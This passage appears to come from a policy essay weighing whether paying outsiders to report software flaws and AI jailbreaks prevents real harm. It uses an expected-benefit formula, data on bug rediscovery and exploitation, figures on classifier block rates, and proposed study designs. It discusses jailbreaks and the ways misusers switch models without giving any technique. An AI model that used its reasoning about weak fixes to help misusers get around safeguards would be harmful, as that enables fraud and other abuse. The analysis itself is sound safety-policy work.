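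Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student's scam jailbreak would let fraudsters steal $100,000 if they found it in time, and that there is a 20% chance they would. A fix would prevent half of the harm. Leaks, staff time and false alarms cost a total of $4,000. The expected net benefit of reporting is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000 − $4,000 = $6,000.

If most of the fraudsters switch to another chatbot after the fix, *f* might be only 0.1. The net benefit is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 − 4 = −2, so the fix is a net loss, although the company does the same work as in the first case. The fix breaks even when *f* is 0.2.

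The chance *b* depends on how quickly misusers would find the flaw compared with how quickly it would close for other reasons. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a study of two web browsers, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) point out that a report is worth little if the company's own staff would have found the flaw before any attacker did, or if the software would have become obsolete first. If misusers find a flaw at a constant rate *m* and it closes for other reasons at a constant rate *c*, then *b* = *m*/(*m* + *c*). With invented rates of *m* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4 a year, *b* is 0.1/0.5, the 20% in the example.

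### How often two people find the same flaw

Software researchers have debated *b* for two decades. As Atefi and colleagues recount, Rescorla argued in 2005 that fixing flaws proactively might do little good, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers would almost never have found the flaw themselves, *b* is close to zero and only the drawbacks remain. The argument fails if people often find the same flaw independently.

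Two estimates supported different conclusions. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private stockpile of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. In *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Schneier (2017) presented work with Trey Herr and Christopher Morris on flaws in products from several companies. Atefi and colleagues later analysed the public records of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome.

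| Source | Flaws studied | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private stockpile | 5.7% within a year |
| Schneier and co-authors | More than 4,300 flaws from several companies | 15–20% within a year |
| Atefi and colleagues | Flaws in released versions of Chromium | 8.63% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Flaws in released versions of Firefox | 9.27% |

The choice of flaws probably explains much of the gap. A stockpile contains flaws that somebody has kept secret, so they are likely to be unusually hard to find. Flaws in popular browsers and phones have many more people looking for them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the stockpile was small and possibly untypical. The estimates also depend on the data and the period. An earlier version of the Herr paper, *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), put the rate at 12.7% for about 2,600 flaws.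 In the joint Black Hat talk *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), Ablon warned that the time interval can change the percentage significantly.

Rediscovery is most likely soon after the first report. For unpatched Chromium flaws, Atefi and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of rediscovery on day *t* is roughly 0.01 × *t*^(−0.7), or about 1% on the first day, 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. They infer that only a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

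Some duplicate reports are not independent discoveries. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) warns that researchers talk to each other and that news of one flaw leads others to search the same product. It has also noticed that bounties can tempt a finder to share a discovery with friends so several people can report it and split a larger payout.

None of these rates measures *b* directly. They overstate it because the second finder is often another honest researcher, and understate it because criminals who find a flaw don't file duplicate reports. The evidence shows that rediscovery is not negligible, at least in popular software, but not how often a flaw is reported before an attacker finds it.

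### Which flaws attackers use

Another approach is to count the flaws that attackers exploit. More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI, found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

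This figure suggests that most reports concern flaws nobody would have used. But the share held steady while the total grew much larger, so the number of exploited flaws more than doubled. The 1.4% is also an imperfect guide to *b*, because companies patch many flaws before attackers get to them and some attacks go unnoticed.

Exploitation was even rarer in the browser records, where Atefi and colleagues identified only 37 exploited flaws among 25,358 valid reports for Chromium and 18 among 6,066 for Firefox. Bounty hunters sometimes looked in different places from attackers. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of those outsiders reported. The component attackers exploited most often was relatively rare in outsiders' reports.

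These comparisons are rough because they include only 55 exploited flaws, and attackers prefer serious flaws. Still, the comparisons suggest that a company could prevent more harm by directing rewards towards the flaws attackers want. One reason to pay outsiders is that, in the same study, they reported different types of flaw from the companies' own teams.

### What happened when finders got paid

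The cost of bounties is easier to measure than their effect on harm. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of payments by Chrome and Firefox. Chrome had paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, an average of roughly $1,160, and Firefox about $570,000 for 190, an average of roughly $3,000. Outsiders in the two programmes reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to Network Computing, the researchers put the daily cost at $485 for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team.

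These figures are good evidence that bounties are a cheap way to find flaws, but they don't show whether attackers would have used those flaws. Newer research has the same limit. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) estimates how Google's incentives affect the number and quality of the reports it receives, but doesn't measure attacks.

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, came closer to measuring harm. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, which software at 960 client sites had raised when it detected traffic that looked like an attack. They compared flaws that researchers had sold through two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, with flaws disclosed without payment, allowing for differences such as how complex an attack would be and whether a patch was available.

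Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws with full data. Paid disclosure made no significant difference to whether attackers exploited a flaw within the two years, but it did seem to delay them. The odds of exploitation in the first week were about 74% lower for flaws that went through a paid programme. That estimate relies on only 39 flaws, and if payment had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large up to one time in ten.

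The clearest result was that paid disclosure reduced the volume of alerts. In the researchers' model of 343 flaws, it lowered the natural logarithm of the daily number of alerts by 0.33, which means about 28% fewer alerts. The same researchers later also reported a lower risk of exploitation.

This is encouraging, but an alert records a suspicious message, not a theft, and some alerts are false alarms. Researchers also chose which flaws to sell, so the two groups may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for. Because both groups consisted of disclosed flaws, the study compares paid with unpaid disclosure and does not test whether reporting a flaw is better than not reporting it. Ransbotham and colleagues themselves ask whether the payments led to new research or only rewarded people who would have disclosed flaws anyway.

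*Does the Outsider Help?*, a study of data breaches at companies, found that adopting a bounty increased the number of breaches, although it reduced them at firms that were highly averse to risk. One possible reason for the increase is that a bounty attracts malicious hackers as well as honest ones. A company may also open a bounty because it expects trouble, or detect more breaches once outsiders are looking. More cautious firms might avoid the increase by preparing better before they invite people in, but that is a guess. Breaches measure harm much more directly than reports do, so this result is a reason not to assume that every bounty helps.

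### The effects of publication

Publishing a flaw can speed up its repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors release patches sooner after disclosure. Publishing a flaw can also help attackers. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) found that disclosing flaws in full, rather than to a limited audience, made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack.

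Publishing working attack code is more dangerous than publishing a warning. An analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities found that releasing such code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem more urgently, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. This may be consistent with Arora and colleagues, since a vendor may write a patch faster without its customers installing it faster.

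Publication may prevent more harm by shortening the life of a flaw, but it increases *D* in the formula. A private report with a deadline for publication is meant to shorten the flaw's life without increasing *D* much.

### What carries over to AI

Gray Swan's contest on AI agents suggested that many jailbreaks are easy to find, which makes *b* high. If misusers would find a jailbreak at a rate of 2 a year, and it would otherwise close at a rate of 0.5 a year, *b* is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A universal jailbreak of strong classifiers is much harder to find, so *b* may be low, but once someone finds one, it can spread to people who could not have found it themselves.

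Easy rediscovery also makes *f* low, because someone who can easily find one jailbreak can easily find another. Suppose a chatbot has 50 equally easy jailbreaks, *b* is 0.9 for each, and repairing one prevents a fiftieth of the harm. Then *b* × *f* is 0.018. If another chatbot has only two jailbreaks, both hard to find, *b* might be 0.1, but repairing one could prevent half of the harm, making the product 0.05, nearly three times as much. These numbers are invented, and the first case is generous, because a misuser with 49 alternatives may lose nothing. A company therefore gains more from reports when its safeguards are already good. It also gains more from fixing a weakness behind many jailbreaks than from blocking a single wording.

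Someone misusing a model can also switch to another one. A fraudster can get a convincing message from any competent model, and Anthropic's ban had no effect on the surveillance system in Mali, which ran on local models. Software attackers can similarly look for another flaw or another target, but a thief who wants one bank's records still has to get into that bank.

Suppose a repair stops 90% of attempts, but 70% of the people it stops get what they want elsewhere. Then *f* is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and with the other numbers from the scam example, the net benefit is 1.4. If 80% succeed elsewhere, *f* is 0.18 and the net benefit is −0.4, although the company could truthfully advertise a 90% block rate in both cases.

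Sharing the report can help with part of this problem. If only one of the three companies blocks the student's jailbreak, the fraudsters can use the same wording on the other two companies' models. If all three block it, the fraudsters have to do more work. But no developer can repair a model that the fraudsters have already downloaded.

How much this matters depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best model. An old model is good enough to write scam messages. A weaker model helping with a biological weapon might make mistakes that a novice could not spot, so blocking such help from the best model could still prevent a large share of the harm. That share will shrink if downloadable models catch up, so a repair that is worthwhile now can lose its value.

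*H* varies far more between AI flaws than the payouts in most bounty tables do. Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million of harm, but misusers have only a one-in-500 chance of exploiting it. If a fix prevents half of the harm, *b* × *f* × *H* is $10,000, the same as for the scam jailbreak in the first example. A company that looked only at how often people used a flaw would ignore this one. But nobody has a reliable estimate of *b* for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a small error in *b* can greatly change the result.

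Disclosure also has different risks in AI. A browser patch can show attackers where the flaw was before every user has installed it. An AI company can repair its own service for everyone at once, without publishing any code. But a jailbreak often works as soon as someone posts it, and Longpre and colleagues report that people post many on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. The same wording may also work on other companies' models and on downloaded ones, so *D* may remain high long after the first company has fixed its product.

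The downside *C* is usually larger as well. A typical software patch removes a bug that no honest user wanted, but a new AI safeguard can reject honest requests for as long as it runs, as programmers found after the Fable 5 repair. With millions of users, a low rate of false alarms can easily outweigh a small reduction in scams, but it takes many more false alarms to outweigh a reduction in the risk of a pandemic.

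### What AI companies measure

AI companies publish many figures about their defences, but the usual ones do not include harm.

| Published figure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Anthropic's classifier stops the reported Fable 5 technique over 99% of the time | What people do after the model refuses |
| Reports received | Google got more than 140 reports about generative AI in a year | Whether misusers would have found the flaws |
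| Money paid | Google paid more than $17 million across all its programmes | The harm that the flaws would have caused |
| Accounts banned | Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse | Whether the owners came back or changed models |

Such figures can also appear to improve when harm has not fallen. A company might ban twice as many accounts because it has got better at detecting misuse, or because misuse has doubled. Reports may fall because the product has become safer, or because researchers have given up on the programme.

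Incident databases record something closer to harm, though they favor newsworthy cases. Piao and colleagues compared public incidents with disclosure policies and found that policies often addressed a type of flaw only after incidents had occurred. They did not test whether a company's incidents became rarer after it began accepting reports. Longpre and colleagues expect FLARE-AI to speed up repairs, which would be useful, but the problem with *f* applies however fast the repair is.

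Block rates give some information about *f*. A repair that stops only 10% of attempts cannot prevent much harm directly. But a high block rate gives only an upper limit on *f*, because blocked misusers may succeed elsewhere. So far, the case that fixing reported flaws reduces harm from AI relies mostly on such limits and on analogies with software.

### Benefits beyond a single repair

Even if most repairs achieve little individually, a programme might still prevent harm, for example by deterring misuse. If outsiders keep finding and closing the easiest routes, a casual misuser may give up. Ransbotham and colleagues borrow a similar idea from criminology, that making a target harder to attack lowers the expected reward for attacking it. But they add that attackers then move on to other vulnerabilities, so deterrence works best when those are hard to exploit too.

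Reports also reveal weaknesses that companies had not considered. The exchange classifier, which Anthropic built after testers exposed a weakness in its older classifiers, can stop jailbreaks that nobody had reported. The formula for a single report leaves out this benefit unless *H* includes the harm from every flaw of the same kind. If companies share what they learn, a report about one model can also improve another company's next model.

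Public reports can also help customers and governments. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could ask how quickly each developer repairs serious flaws, and a regulator could notice that a company had ignored repeated warnings. Both need to see the reports, or at least reliable statistics about them, so a private bounty that requires permanent secrecy provides very little of this benefit.

Atefi and colleagues note that a bounty also signals a company's commitment to security. That signal is useful only if it is accurate. A company could open a small programme with a large maximum reward while postponing a more expensive measure, such as a longer test before release or the removal of a dangerous feature. Customers who saw the bounty would not know that the company had postponed the other measure.

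Some evidence suggests that outside help can displace in-house work. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* examined the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in widely used software. After the programme began, in-house contributors reported fewer bugs and suggested fewer improvements, although it did not pay outsiders for improvements. The study's explanation for the decline is competition from outsiders and lost chances to learn from one task while doing another.

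The result supports the worry but is not conclusive for AI. Outsiders may have found more bugs than the in-house contributors stopped reporting, in which case the software still became safer. An AI company can also tell its staff to keep testing, whereas contributors to a shared project can often choose what to work on. The harm from replacing internal testing with a bounty depends on how much testing the company would otherwise have done. A bounty may be a poor substitute for another month of testing, but even a weak programme is better than no testing at all.

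### How to find out

If companies open reporting programmes at different times, a study could compare harm before and after they open. Companies that have not yet opened one would show what would have happened without it. Researchers would subtract the change in harm at these companies from the change at companies that opened early, a method known as difference-in-differences. The order in which companies open programmes should be random, because those that choose to open one early may already be safer, or may have just had a scandal.

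Comparing companies with and without bounties would overstate the reduction in harm if misusers moved between them. Suppose two companies' chatbots each contribute to 50 frauds a month. One company opens a bounty and repairs its chatbot's flaws, so fraudsters move 10 of those frauds to the other chatbot. The counts become 40 and 60. Subtracting the second chatbot's change from the first's gives (40 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −20, an apparent reduction of 20 frauds a month, but the total is still 100.

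A better study would vary the type of misuse. Several large developers could open a joint reporting programme for one type after another, such as scams and sexual images of real people, in an order that researchers draw at random. A fraudster who finds scams harder is unlikely to switch to making sexual images. The researchers would count all harm of each type, whichever model people had used, so they would not mistake a move to downloaded models for a reduction in harm.

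The counts of harm would have to come from outside the programme, such as from banks, helplines and victim surveys. Otherwise, a new reporting channel could make harm appear to rise just because more people had somewhere to report it.

Such a study would need a lot of data. Suppose criminals use AI in 10% of scams and a programme prevents a fifth of those. The total number of scams would fall by only 2%. If scams were independent events, researchers would need about 38,000 in each of the four counts (early and late group, before and after) to distinguish that fall from chance at the usual 95% level. Real scams come in waves, so researchers would need more. There are certainly enough scams for this, but a police raid or a new payment rule could affect one type of misuse and not another, so the study would also need to cover many types of misuse.

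This method cannot work for biological weapons because there are too few attacks to count. Researchers could instead measure how much time and money a skilled tester needs to get dangerous help before and after a repair, letting the tester use any available model, including those with downloadable weights. If the tester still needs as much time and money, the repair has probably prevented little. If the tester needs a hundred times as much, some attackers will probably fail or give up, but researchers could not tell how many.

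Developers could begin with a smaller study of their own records. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company could search past conversations for anyone who had already used it to do harm. Several hundred such searches would give a rough estimate of *b*. After each repair, staff could check whether the same accounts gave up, found another wording or stopped using the service. Most companies cannot fix everything at once, so they could also repair the less dangerous flaws in random order and compare misuse of the repaired and unrepaired ones. These studies would need strict privacy rules. They also would not show whether a fraudster who left the service had stopped committing fraud or had downloaded another model.
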